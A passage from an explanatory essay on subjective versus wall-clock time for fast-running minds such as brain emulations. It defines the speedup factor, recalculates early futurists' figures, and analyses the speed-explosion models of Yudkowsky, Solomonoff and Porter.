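# Subjective Time and Wall-Clock Time for Accelerated Minds

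## The two clocks and the ratio between them

In writing about accelerated minds, subjective time means the amount of mental life a mind has gone through, and wall-clock time means the time that passes meanwhile on an ordinary clock outside that mind. In people, the two match so closely that nobody needs separate words for them. They could differ for a mind running on a computer, since a computer can carry out the same sequence of steps quickly or slowly. Claims about such minds tend to use both measures in one sentence. In "a year of thought in half a minute", for example, the year is subjective time and the half minute is wall-clock time.

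The usual example is an upload, or whole brain emulation, which is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to think as that brain did. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, sketch how someone might make one. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices finely enough to capture every neuron and connection. They would combine this map with a theory of how each type of neuron and synapse (the junction between two neurons) behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. The upload could live in a virtual world or control a robot body, but nobody has yet made one from a human brain.

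Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that matches the outputs in another way a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style but will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. Because an emulation goes through the same steps as the brain, we can ask how long the brain would have taken to complete them. The diary model doesn't go through those steps, so its subjective time would have to be defined some other way.

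### Why the speed could vary

Brains are slow by the standards of electronics. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, Bostrom and Yudkowsky note, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, roughly one two-millionth of the speed of light. The economist Robin Hanson has tried to turn this gap into a number. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines an economy of emulations ("ems"), and the chapter *Scales* arrives at a speedup of about a million by two routes:

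- Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster than signals in nerve fibres.
- A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about one and a half trillionths of a second, some 10 billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 of those switching cycles to work out whether one neuron fires, the emulation would still run about a million times faster than the brain.

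The 10,000 cycles are an assumption, and the chapter makes the result depend on energy and cooling being cheap enough.

Estimates based on actual machines are far lower. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates a maximum of about five times human speed with the computer interconnects of 2026. The emulation has to advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the processors must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step. The arithmetic alone takes about 11 microseconds on the 20,000 chips that the memo assumes, so that machine can't reach ten times human speed, which would allow only 10 microseconds per step. The figure of a million isn't refuted by this, since it concerns hardware that nobody has built, but the gap shows that the achievable speed depends heavily on the hardware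 assumed.

An upload doesn't have to be fast, either. The largest simulation the memo mentions had 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips and ran at about 1/120 of the speed of a brain. An owner might also slow an upload down to save money. Brains do most of their work in parallel, so Hanson expects the cost of hardware to be roughly proportional to speed over a wide range. In the blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, thinking twice as fast costs about twice as much. A mind at half speed needs half the computation but just as much memory, so the savings run out at very low speeds. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* considers this memory cost in asking how slow the slowest ems would be.

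### Converting between the clocks

External time, or wall-clock time, is time as an ordinary clock outside the mind measures it. Many authors write "objective time" for the same thing. Subjective time is the amount of mental life a mind has gone through, measured by how long the same process would take in an ordinary human brain. The speedup factor, k, is subjective time divided by external time. For a mind that runs at a steady speed, then:

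**subjective time = k × external time**

An ordinary person has a k of 1, and a paused upload has a k of 0. Hanson's "kilo-em" has a k of 1,000, and his "milli-em" has a k of one-thousandth. Dividing a length of subjective time by k gives the wall-clock time it takes.

| k | One external second holds | One external day holds | A subjective year takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 subjective seconds | 2.4 subjective hours | 10 external years |
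| 10 | 10 subjective seconds | 10 subjective days | 36.5 external days |
| 1,000 | 16.7 subjective minutes | 2.7 subjective years | 8.8 external hours |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 subjective days | about 2,740 subjective years | 31.6 external seconds |

Published figures often differ slightly from these because of rounding. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give 31 seconds for a subjective year at a millionfold speedup and eight and a half hours for a millennium, where the formula gives 31.6 seconds and 8.8 hours. A subjective year at k = 1,000 and a subjective millennium at k = 1,000,000 both take 8.8 hours of wall-clock time, so it is easy to match that duration to the wrong speedup.

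The table also helps convert loose descriptions into values of k. A post at Econlib (2016) describes ems that "subjectively experience years in a single objective day". Experiencing two years in a day requires a k of about 730, so the phrase fits Hanson's kilo-ems, who experience about 2.7 years per day.

A mind need not keep one speed. Hanson expects ems to change speed by moving to different hardware, and in that case one adds up the subjective time from each short stretch of external time:

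**subjective time = ∫ k(t) dt**

where t is external time. Sometimes k depends on how far the mind has got in its own life, and the sum has to run the other way:

**external time = ∫ ds / k(s)**

where s is subjective time.

When an upload's speed varies, its overall k is the average of its speeds weighted by external time. *Fast Em Bosses* suggests running a worker's sleep and leisure very fast to shorten the time away from the job. Suppose an upload works for eight hours at k = 1 and then rests for sixteen subjective hours at k = 1,000. The rest lasts 58 seconds on the wall clock, so the whole subjective day takes eight hours and 58 seconds. The upload has spent two-thirds of its subjective day at k = 1,000, yet its overall k is only about 3, because the slow stretch takes up nearly all the external time. Weighting by subjective time would give 667, which greatly overstates how far the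 upload gets ahead of the people around it.

### The falling coffee mug

Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate the ratio with an upload that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the world through a video camera. When somebody drops a coffee mug, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug falls. One external second is 1,000 subjective seconds, or about 17 minutes.

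A mug dropped from one metre lands after about 0.45 seconds, not a full second, which gives the upload seven and a half minutes. That is enough for the emails, though perhaps not for much of the newspaper. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a similar passage from Bostrom's 2014 writing, in which a teacup falls for "several hours" in front of a mind at k = 10,000. From one metre it would fall for 75 subjective minutes, and a three-hour fall would take a drop of nearly six metres. "Several hours" is therefore somewhat exaggerated, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

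The mug still accelerates at the usual rate and hits the floor at the usual speed, and the upload and the person who dropped it can agree on when it breaks. "The world slows down" and "the mind speeds up" describe the same ratio, first as it looks to the upload and then as it looks from the room. At k = 1,000,000, "a year passes in seconds" and "a second lasts for days" also describe one ratio, because a subjective year takes 31.6 external seconds and an external second contains 11.6 subjective days. The two phrases seem contradictory if every duration is read off the same clock, so stating which clock each duration refers to avoids the confusion.

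The upload notices that the outside world looks slow only because it has a camera. *Simulating Space and Time* (Whitworth, 2010) gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. One computer takes twenty minutes to bring the grid to a certain state, and a faster one takes two seconds. The grid goes through the same events in both runs, so the same amount of simulated time passes. Similarly, if an upload lived in a sealed virtual world that ran on the same hardware and sped up along with it, the upload could not work out its own k from anything it saw.

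### How this differs from relativity

The slowed time an accelerated mind experiences differs from Einstein's time dilation, a well-tested effect in which clocks that move differently, or sit at different depths in a gravitational field, measure different amounts of time between the same two meetings. A traveller on a very fast spaceship comes home having aged less than the people who stayed behind, and the traveller's watch shows the same shorter time, having kept pace with the traveller's heartbeat and thoughts. An ordinary clock bolted to the computer of a thousandfold upload agrees with every other clock in the building, but the upload can think for 17 minutes between two of the clock's ticks.

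Conitzer (2020), in *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective*, separates the two effects with a product, using a person on a space station:

**mental operations per Earth second = mental operations per station second × station seconds per Earth second**

The first factor covers thinking speed and falls if the person is under anaesthetic, while the second covers relativity. Conitzer's point is that a single case can involve both. For example, if an upload has a k of 1,000 by the clock beside it, and its ship is so fast that one second passes aboard for every ten on Earth, it experiences 100 subjective seconds per Earth second. The ship's motion reduces the upload's rate relative to Earth by nine-tenths without slowing its thinking by the ship's clock.

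This also settles a question raised in *Sentience and clock speed*, a forum thread that Tomasik (2011) opened about the mug passage. Another poster asked what to say if an AI ran faster than a human from one point of reference and slower from another. Tomasik replied that the comparison between AI and human was "orthogonal" to special relativity, which seems right. Observers in relative motion can disagree about how fast a distant computer runs by their own clocks, but they must agree on how many mental operations it completes between two ticks of the clock beside it, so k is best defined by that clock.

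The essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* describes a room from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z* in which a year passes for every day outside, a speedup of 365, and calls it a reverse twin paradox. Time itself runs faster in the room, so the occupants need a year's food and come out a year older, and cheese left on a shelf would ripen for a year. An upload at k = 365 also gets a year of thought per day, but only its thinking speeds up, so cheese beside its computer would age just one day.

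### Other meanings of "subjective time"

Psychologists and neuroscientists commonly use "subjective time" in a different sense, to mean how long an experience seems to the person having it, which is more clearly called felt duration. *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024), for instance, deals with the apparent width of the present moment, the felt speed at which time passes and people's explicit estimates of duration. Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish these from the rate of subjective time. Someone who believes it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two has misjudged the time but has not lived through any less of it. A harder case they consider is a stimulant drug that makes thoughts race. They judge that the drug probably changes the basic speed of neural computation very little, and that the brain is jumping between more thoughts and spending less time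 on each. If so, k stays close to 1 however long the experience seems.

The two meanings can blur in moral arguments. *The subject in subjective time*, an essay on how to add up wellbeing, favours subjective time, arguing that it better captures how much experience a subject is having. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also propose that subjective duration is the one that counts morally, but they mean the duration that k measures. The definition of k leaves open whether a faster mind would feel more time pass.

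Other writers measure work-equivalent time, which is the time a human would need to produce the same work. The result depends on the working hours assumed for the human. *On the potential of superfast minds* describes an emulation at k = 1,000,000 that does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight external hours at that speed are eight million subjective hours, or about 913 calendar years, which is close to the claimed millennium. But a human researcher works perhaps 2,000 hours a year. If the emulation never rested and worked as well as that researcher, it would do 4,000 years of the researcher's work in those eight hours.

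## Early futurist figures and why they seem to disagree

Between 1986 and 2008, several futurists and AI researchers published figures for how much a very fast mind could get through in a given period of ordinary time. Most of them assumed a speedup of a million, yet their results look incompatible. In one, a machine finishes a year's work in ten seconds. In another, a subjective year takes 31 seconds, and in a third it takes a minute. An hour is equated with one lifetime or with several centuries. Most of the arithmetic is correct for a year of 365.25 days, or 8,766 hours. The larger gaps arise mainly because the authors count different things as a year.

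### How Drexler got to a million, and then to ten million

The earliest of these figures comes from *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the engineer K. Eric Drexler about nanotechnology, or machinery built atom by atom. Drexler imagines hardware wired like a human brain, with electronic parts in place of neurons, and estimates its speed by comparing those parts with neurons.

Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and Drexler says the experimental electronic switches of the time were a hundred million times faster. He rounded up from about 83 million, since the switch was a transistor that took slightly over 12 trillionths of a second. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. A brain needs both switching and signal travel, so the smaller improvement limits the overall speedup. Drexler therefore settles on a millionfold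 speedup.

The speedup depends on how much of the brain's delay comes from synapses and how much from signals in transit. If each accounted for half, Drexler's factors would make the whole about two million times faster. If transit accounted for only a tenth, the speedup would be about nine million. Drexler's estimate of a million is therefore cautious under these assumptions. It is also crude, as Drexler says, because besides switching, synapses change their responses with experience, and they form and disappear over a lifetime. To address this, Drexler proposes giving each artificial synapse a tiny mechanical computer that would adjust the switch as the brain's chemistry does.

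The figure of ten million comes from making the device smaller. Drexler allots one nanocomputer of 0.0003 cubic microns to each of a quadrillion synapses, for a total of 0.3 cubic centimetres. Memory takes another 0.3 cubic centimetres, and the wires add about 0.01 cubic centimetres. The whole device would fit in a cube one centimetre on a side, while a brain would roughly fill a cube ten centimetres on a side. Signals in the device would travel a million times faster over a tenth of the distance, so they would arrive ten million times sooner.

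Allowing for heat lowers the figure. Drexler's worked example is a design he calls conservative, which runs a million times faster than a brain and gives off a million times as much heat. It is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, cooled by water forced through it and supplied with 15 megawatts, a million times the roughly 15 watts a brain uses. Drexler suspects that this overstates the heat. A circuit running a million times faster needs a million times the current, and heating from electrical resistance rises with the square of the current. But copper conducts about 40 million times better than a neuron, so by this estimate the resistive heating would rise only 25,000-fold.

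Drexler gives both figures, one million and ten million, and they don't conflict. Ten million is the speedup that the signal paths would allow in a very compact device, while one million is the speedup of the machine whose output he then calculates.

### An engineer's year in ten seconds

Drexler says this machine does as much design work every ten seconds as a human engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. The ten seconds are wall-clock time, and the year is work-equivalent time.

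At k = 1,000,000, ten seconds equal ten million subjective seconds, or 2,778 hours. An engineer who works eight hours every day of the year works 2,920 hours, which the machine would match in 10.5 seconds. Drexler's figure of ten seconds is therefore right to within about five per cent. The figure holds only if the machine designs as well as the engineer and never rests, so that each subjective day of 24 hours yields three working days. The machine must also not have to wait for experiments, which Drexler expects to speed up by a similar factor at the molecular scale.

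A subjective year in the ordinary sense includes the nights, so over an hour the two units drift far apart:

| Unit | Hours in one year | Wall-clock time per year | Years per external hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective calendar year | 8,766 | 31.6 seconds | 114 |
| Drexler's working year, eight hours every day | 2,920 | 10.5 seconds | 342 |
| Working year with weekends and holidays off | 2,000 | 7.2 seconds | 500 |

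Taking the ten seconds as exact gives 360 of Drexler's working years per hour, and the recalculated 10.5 seconds gives 342. Drexler writes that the machine completes "the work of centuries" in an hour, which fits either number but would be a stretch for 114 years.

A reader who overlooks the eight-hour day could easily misread the passage. A calendar year has 31.6 million seconds, so a machine that lived through a year in ten seconds would have a k of about 3.2 million. That figure appears nowhere in the book, but it could be mistaken for a compromise because it falls between Drexler's one million and ten million.

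Drexler is less careful with the unit in the next chapter, where fast AI systems design an elaborate spacesuit in a morning. He explains in a note that, at a million times human speed, they could do "several centuries' worth of design work" in that time. A four-hour morning holds about 1,370 of the working years he defined one chapter earlier, but only 456 subjective calendar years. He may have switched to calendar years for the note, or he may have accepted a large understatement. The difference doesn't affect the spacesuit example.

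### A century in a month and a year in a minute

The roboticist Hans Moravec reviewed Drexler's book early on, in a *Book Review* (1986) for *Technology Review*. Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, gives its own figures, most of them for a much slower mind than the one in Drexler's book. In the article, a robot surgeon copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer, while the computer runs slowly enough to stay in step with the remaining tissue. Afterwards the patient turns a control marked "speed" from slow to fast and thinks a thousand times faster.

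At that setting, Moravec writes, a month of external events will fill "a subjective span of a century". A thousand months make 83 years, so Moravec rounded up by a fifth. A full century would take 36.5 days, or need a k of 1,200 to fit into one month. Moravec's point is that the upload will need a bigger long-term memory, which is about as true after 83 years as after 100.

Moravec is much less precise about reactions. He says the upload has hours, "subjectively speaking", to deal with situations that used to call for an instant response, but "minutes" would have been the right word. At k = 1,000, a quarter of a second, roughly the time a person takes to react to something seen, gives about four subjective minutes. Two subjective hours need 7.2 external seconds. In that time, the dropped object in Moravec's own example would fall about 250 metres, ignoring air resistance.

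The same article describes a mind with a k of a million, whose extra speed would come from nuclear reactions rather than electronics. Moravec supposes that someone has found life on a neutron star, the extremely dense remnant of a collapsed star, and beams a copy of their mind into a robot built there from neutron matter. Nuclear reactions run about a million times faster than chemical ones, so the copy might think a million times faster. It beams home a subjective year of memories "perhaps a minute later."

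A minute at that speed is 1.9 subjective years, so the published figure is low by nearly half. Moravec's "perhaps" suggests that he wasn't aiming for precision, and it is simplest to treat the minute as a round number. The travel time of the messages could also account for the difference. If the original body waited about 4.3 million kilometres from the star, the two transmissions would take 28 seconds and leave 32 for the visit, which is almost exactly one subjective year. But Moravec gives no such distance, and the nearest known neutron stars are hundreds of light-years from Earth.

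The neutron star is also a rare case in which relativity would matter. Gravity at the surface of a typical neutron star slows clocks by roughly a fifth relative to distant ones. If the copy thought a million times faster by a local clock, it would experience about 1.5 years during a minute measured far away.

### Calendar years at a millionfold speedup

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expressed subjective time in calendar years. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) suggested that artificial minds might think a million times faster than people do, so that half a minute might seem as long as a year and an hour as long as a human lifetime. At that speed, half a minute equals 347 subjective days, about five per cent short of a year, and an hour equals 114 subjective years. That is well above the average lifespan of 75 years that Minsky cites, but close to the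 115 years he gives as the apparent limit of human life.

Minsky and Drexler both describe what a machine a million times faster than a brain would do with one hour, which is a million subjective hours. Minsky equates that hour with one lifetime, and Drexler equates it with centuries of work. Minsky also describes how long half a minute would "seem", which is a claim about felt duration that the arithmetic alone can't support.

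Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, calculated that a mind running a million times faster would experience a year in 31 seconds and a millennium in eight and a half hours, figures that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later repeated. Unlike Drexler, Yudkowsky argues for the millionfold speedup without describing a machine. He notes that neurons are slow and that they waste energy. Each synaptic operation uses about 15,000 attojoules (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule), while the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature is 0.003 attojoules. From these gaps he argues that physics permits a brain a million times faster without making it smaller or colder, which is a weaker claim than predicting that anyone will build one.

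Yudkowsky seems to have dropped the fraction from 31.6 seconds instead of rounding up. Elsewhere in the chapter, a week at a millionfold speedup becomes 19,500 subjective years, but the exact figure is 19,165. Dividing the 604,800 seconds in a week by 31 gives 19,510, so the larger number very probably comes from using a 31-second year. Similarly, a thousand 31-second years take 8.6 hours, close to the published eight and a half. None of these errors exceeds about three per cent.

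In the short web essay *What about the Singularity?*, Kuipers (2006) gives the most exact of the early figures. He imagines that his laboratory finishes a human-level AI at noon on a Friday, leaves the computers on and comes back at noon on Monday. If the AI runs a million times faster than a person, those 72 hours give it "over 8200 years, subjective time" (8,214 by calculation). The same weekend would be nearly 24,700 of Drexler's working years.

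Kuipers puts electronic speeds at six to eight orders of magnitude above the brain's. The weekend calculation uses the bottom of that range; at the top, the AI would have 821,000 years. He thinks that even in the shorter period, the AI would most likely go insane from boredom. Moravec raised the same worry about a mind only a thousand times faster, and proposed that the upload edit its own program to delay boredom.

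All these calculations hold k fixed, unlike Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about computers that keep doubling in speed. Set side by side, the figures compare as follows:

| Author | Published figure | k | Recalculated | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drexler | A year of eight-hour days in 10 seconds | 1,000,000 | 10.5 seconds | Rounded |
| Drexler | Several centuries of design work in a morning | 1,000,000 | About 1,370 working years in four hours | Loose, or a change of unit |
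| Moravec | A subjective century in a month | 1,000 | 83 years | Rounded up by a fifth |
| Moravec | Subjective hours for an instant reaction | 1,000 | 17 minutes per external second | Loose |
| Moravec | A subjective year in a minute | 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | Loose |
| Minsky | A year in half a minute | 1,000,000 | 0.95 years | Rounded |
| Minsky | A lifetime in an hour | 1,000,000 | 114 years | Fits the longest lives |
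| Yudkowsky | A subjective year in 31 seconds | 1,000,000 | 31.6 seconds | Fraction dropped |
| Yudkowsky | A millennium in 8.5 hours | 1,000,000 | 8.8 hours | Rounded down |
| Kuipers | Over 8,200 years in 72 hours | 1,000,000 | 8,214 years | Accurate |

### Where the apparent contradictions come from

The size of a disagreement often indicates its cause. A difference of a few per cent is nearly always rounding, and even Moravec's generous figure of a century is only a fifth too long. A factor of about three suggests that one figure is based on calendar years and the other on eight-hour days. With a 2,000-hour working year, the factor rises to 4.4. Converting everything to hours removes the problem, because an external hour at k = 1,000,000 contains a million subjective hours however a year is defined.

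Inverting the ratio causes far larger errors. At k = 1,000, a month of external time is 83 subjective years, while a month of subjective time takes 44 external minutes. Either could answer the question "How long is a month for this mind?" The two answers differ by a factor of a million, the square of k, because one comes from multiplying by k and the other from dividing by it. At k = 1,000,000, the same mistake would put the answer off by a factor of a trillion. The mistake can go unnoticed at k = 1,000 because 44 minutes and 83 years both sound plausible for a fast mind.

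Fractions written in words can cause a smaller error of the same kind. Yudkowsky describes the fastest nerve signals, at 150 metres per second, as travelling at "a half-millionth the speed of light". This is correct if it means half of one millionth. A reader who takes it as one divided by half a million gets 600 metres per second, which is four times too fast.

#### Fast parts and fast minds

The speed of a component is easy to mistake for the speed of a mind. Drexler's switches were a hundred million times faster than synapses, but his machine was only a million times faster than a brain. Similarly, a mechanical arm small enough to handle molecules could swing back and forth about 50 million times faster than a human arm, but when he compares the pace of experiments, he credits it with only a million times as many actions. Minsky goes straight from chips whose events happen millions of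 times faster than those in brain cells to minds that could think a million times faster. That works as a claim about what someone might one day design, but it doesn't give the speed of a mind on any particular computer.

The numbers in Moravec's article show how wrong that inference can be. He estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, which sends about a million results to the brain ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each result, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec compromises on a factor of 10,000, which gives ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

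The Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day, managed about a billion operations per second. Moravec also notes that neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, while computer components switch billions of times, over a million times as often. Yet by his estimate, a Cray 2 simulating a whole brain would have had a k of one ten-thousandth, even with enough memory, so one subjective second would have taken nearly three hours. Its components were fast, but there were too few of them, and they had to do in sequence what the brain does in parallel.

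People do make this mistake. *Engines Of Creation* and the essays that followed it reasoned about brainlike machines, but *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post about language models, responds to a cruder comparison that it describes as common. Some people compare synapses, which fire 1 to 100 times a second, with a graphics chip's clock, which ticks about a billion times a second, and conclude that AI models think many orders of magnitude faster than humans. Taken at face value, these figures imply a speedup of between ten million and a billion times.

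The post uses the A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, to show that clock speed alone doesn't determine how fast a model writes. The chip needs around 100 microseconds to do one large matrix multiplication efficiently. A typical language model does about 200 of these in sequence to produce each token (a word or a piece of one), and each must wait for the previous one to finish. That takes 20 milliseconds, or about 20 million clock cycles, so the model can write 50 tokens a second. A commenter on the post puts this at about 20 words a second, compared with perhaps one for a person typing quickly, which makes the model about 20 times faster at that one task. Newer hardware changes this factor, but clock speed remains a poor guide to it.

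Another participant argues that a millionfold speedup is still possible if engineers give every connection in the network its own circuit, so that none has to wait its turn. An objector replies that signals would have too far to travel. A chip with a quadrillion such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second. If a brain ticks 1,000 times a second, a single clock for the whole chip could run at most 300 times faster. The proposer answers that designers would spread the circuits over many chips joined by fast optical links, but the objector doubts that this would make each token arrive much sooner. Drexler's estimate of ten million also depends on short distances, since it requires the entire brain to fit into a cubic centimetre.

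The comparison also depends on which firing rate is used for the brain. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky says the fastest neurons fire 1,000 times per second and calls 200 times per second the brain's characteristic speed. Switching between these rates changes any ratio based on them by a factor of five for the same computer.

#### One fast mind or many minds

A million subjective hours in one external hour could come from one mind with a k of a million or from a million ordinary people working for an hour. The totals are equal, but the single mind can follow one chain of thought for 114 subjective years, while each of the people gets an hour. The two cases differ in serial speed, which is how fast one mind completes a chain of thoughts.

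Drexler's book contains both kinds of figure, a paragraph apart. After describing the millionfold machine, he discusses a remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy that a building could hold the equivalent of ten thousand cooperating minds. Drexler adds that a large power plant could run each of them at least ten thousand times faster than a person. If each brain uses 15 watts and heat rises in proportion to speed, that takes 1.5 gigawatts, which is the output of a large plant.

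In one hour, the building's minds would live through a combined 100 million subjective hours, or about 11,400 years, which is a hundred times the sapphire machine's 114 years. Each mind, however, would experience only 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. The building would be better for a job that divides into thousands of independent parts, but the sapphire machine would be a hundred times faster at a proof in which every step depends on the last.

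Kuipers's weekend example can also shift from one measure to the other. He imagines the AI creating a community of similar minds to keep it company. If it made 999 companions at the start and all ran at the same speed, the group would accumulate 8.2 million years of experience by Monday, but no member would be more than 8,214 years older.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* instead recommends comparing total computation. It would count AI cognition as faster "in some important sense" if all the world's AI systems together did vastly more than the 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second it estimates for all human brains. Total computation may be a good measure of how much thinking gets done, but it doesn't measure k, because doubling the number of machines doubles the total without changing the speed of any mind.

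## Speed that doubles every two subjective years

A mind running at a fixed speed gains subjective time on the outside world at a fixed rate. The rate rises if the mind designs faster computers and then moves onto them. Yudkowsky argued in 1996 that minds doing this would reach infinite speed four years after they first matched human researchers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the process a "speed explosion" and distinguished it from the better-known "intelligence explosion", in which machines design cleverer machines; either could happen without the other.

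### From calendar years to years of work

The argument appeared in a reply to Hanson on the Extropians mailing list, where futurists traded ideas by email. Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered that nobody needs to get smarter, because faster computers are enough. A web essay from the same year, which Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes at length, goes through the steps:

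1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Researchers produce each doubling, so it really takes two years of work.
3. When AIs do the research, the work happens in their time, so a doubling takes two subjective years.
4. The first AIs think at human speed and need two external years. They then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three.

The external times form a series with a finite sum:

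**2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years**

The argument depends on the change of clock in steps 2 and 3. Human researchers have a k of 1, so a calendar year and a year of a researcher's life have always been the same length. Yudkowsky (2008) admits in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that the history of computing therefore fits either clock equally well. He prefers the researchers' clock because their thinking and experiments, not the movement of the planets, cause the improvement. In a reply under the same heading, Hanson (1996) wrote that the step to subjective years needed "a bit more detailed argument".

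The series assumes, among other things, that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling took 50 per cent more work than the last, the external times would be 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and the total would rise from four years to eight. If each took twice as much work as the last, every doubling would take two external years and there would be no explosion.

The historical increase is well below that threshold. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about twenty doublings, that is roughly 15 per cent more work for each doubling than for the one before. If a fixed team of AIs faced the same increase, the four years would become 4.7. This doesn't fully answer Hanson, since the increase could steepen. Yudkowsky claimed in his message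 that recursive doubling would outpace the growing difficulty of any task. That can't be true of making computers faster, because the doubling itself depends on that task.

Yudkowsky later used a thought experiment to show why the researchers must run on the computers and not merely use them. Suppose Intel's engineers had to use computers from ten years in the past, or could use ones from ten years in the future. He guessed that a doubling would take nineteen months with the older computers and seventeen with the future ones, instead of eighteen. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky replied that clusters of old machines could do it at modest cost. Either way, the effect is much larger if the engineers are uploads, because moving them to chips six doublings ahead would make their research 64 times faster by the external clock.

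Chalmers notes that by 2010 Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, which predicted a singularity by 2021, was marked "obsolete", and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the date or the argument from hardware trends.

### Solomonoff's growing research community

Chalmers traces the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, likewise credits Solomonoff with the series of two years, one year and half a year. But Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gives no such series. The essay's equations describe a research community that gets larger, and they have no term for how fast its members think:

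**dc/dt = Rx**

**d(ln x)/dt = Ac**

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including both humans and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if the community stays at its original size.

By the first equation, cheaper computing lets the same money add more researchers. By the second, more researchers make computing cheaper faster. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives x in terms of c, and putting that back into the first equation leaves

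**dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R**

Because c appears squared, it grows faster than any exponential and reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community.

| R | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Exact solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
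| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The published times are all five or six weeks too long, perhaps because Solomonoff solved the equation in numerical steps. Sandberg (2009) repeats them unchanged in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. The error is unimportant compared with the effect of spending, though that effect is also surprisingly weak. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper.

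Solomonoff thought the middle row was the most likely. He assumed that ten thousand human-level machines would eventually cost $100 million and that their buyers would spend $10 million a year. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He didn't expect an actual infinity, which in science usually means that the equations have stopped applying. Even a hundredfold increase requires the equations to hold until very late, because c doesn't pass 100 until about six weeks before the infinite point.

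A hundredfold community could consist of a hundred times as many researchers thinking at ordinary speed, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion". Their combined subjective time would go to infinity while each researcher's k stayed at 1. Solomonoff added in an afterthought that one large machine should achieve more than the same computing power split among separate researchers, because its parts could share all their knowledge. But this claim is about productivity and does not determine k.

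### Porter's forty years

Yudkowsky had calculated how long the explosion would take on the external clock. In January 1997 Mitchell Porter, another member of the mailing list, asked how long it would take for the minds inside it. With no limit on speed the answer is forever, so Porter (1997), in *COMP/MISC*, assumed a maximum speed of K times human speed. If each doubling takes M subjective years, then

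**subjective time to maximum speed = M log₂ K**

A million is about 2²⁰, so a millionfold speedup takes twenty doublings. At two subjective years each, that makes 40 subjective years, about one human career.

The result depends only weakly on the maximum speed. Porter took the millionfold limit from Drexler. Raising it to Drexler's higher figure of ten million adds 6.6 subjective years and less than two minutes of external time.

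Porter's message gives two different external times. Porter first says that computing power would become infinite in four years, but then adds up twenty doublings as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, and gets about a minute less than two years. The second calculation starts at one year, as though the AIs were already running at twice human speed during their first doubling. Stopping after twenty doublings can't explain the difference, since it changes either total by only minutes.

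In effect, Porter calculated the wall-clock time for each doubling from the AIs' speed at the end of it, while Yudkowsky used their speed at the start. A third option is to let the speed rise smoothly during each doubling.

| Speed during each doubling | First doubling | Twenty doublings | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting speed | 2 years | 2 minutes short of the limit | 4 years |
| Rising smoothly | 1.44 years | 87 seconds short of the limit | 2.89 years |
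| Final speed | 1 year | 1 minute short of the limit | 2 years |

The subjective total is 40 years in every row. Calculating each doubling's wall-clock time at the starting speed assumes researchers move to new hardware only when the whole doubling is complete. The smooth version assumes they install each small improvement as soon as they make it. Using the final speed would mean they used each computer before they had designed it, so Porter's two years is too short. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the answer lies between 2.9 and four years.

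### Exponential on one clock, hyperbolic on the other

The 2.89 years comes from the formula for external time when k depends on how far a mind has got in its own life. Let s be the subjective years since the AIs matched human speed. Doubling every two subjective years means that

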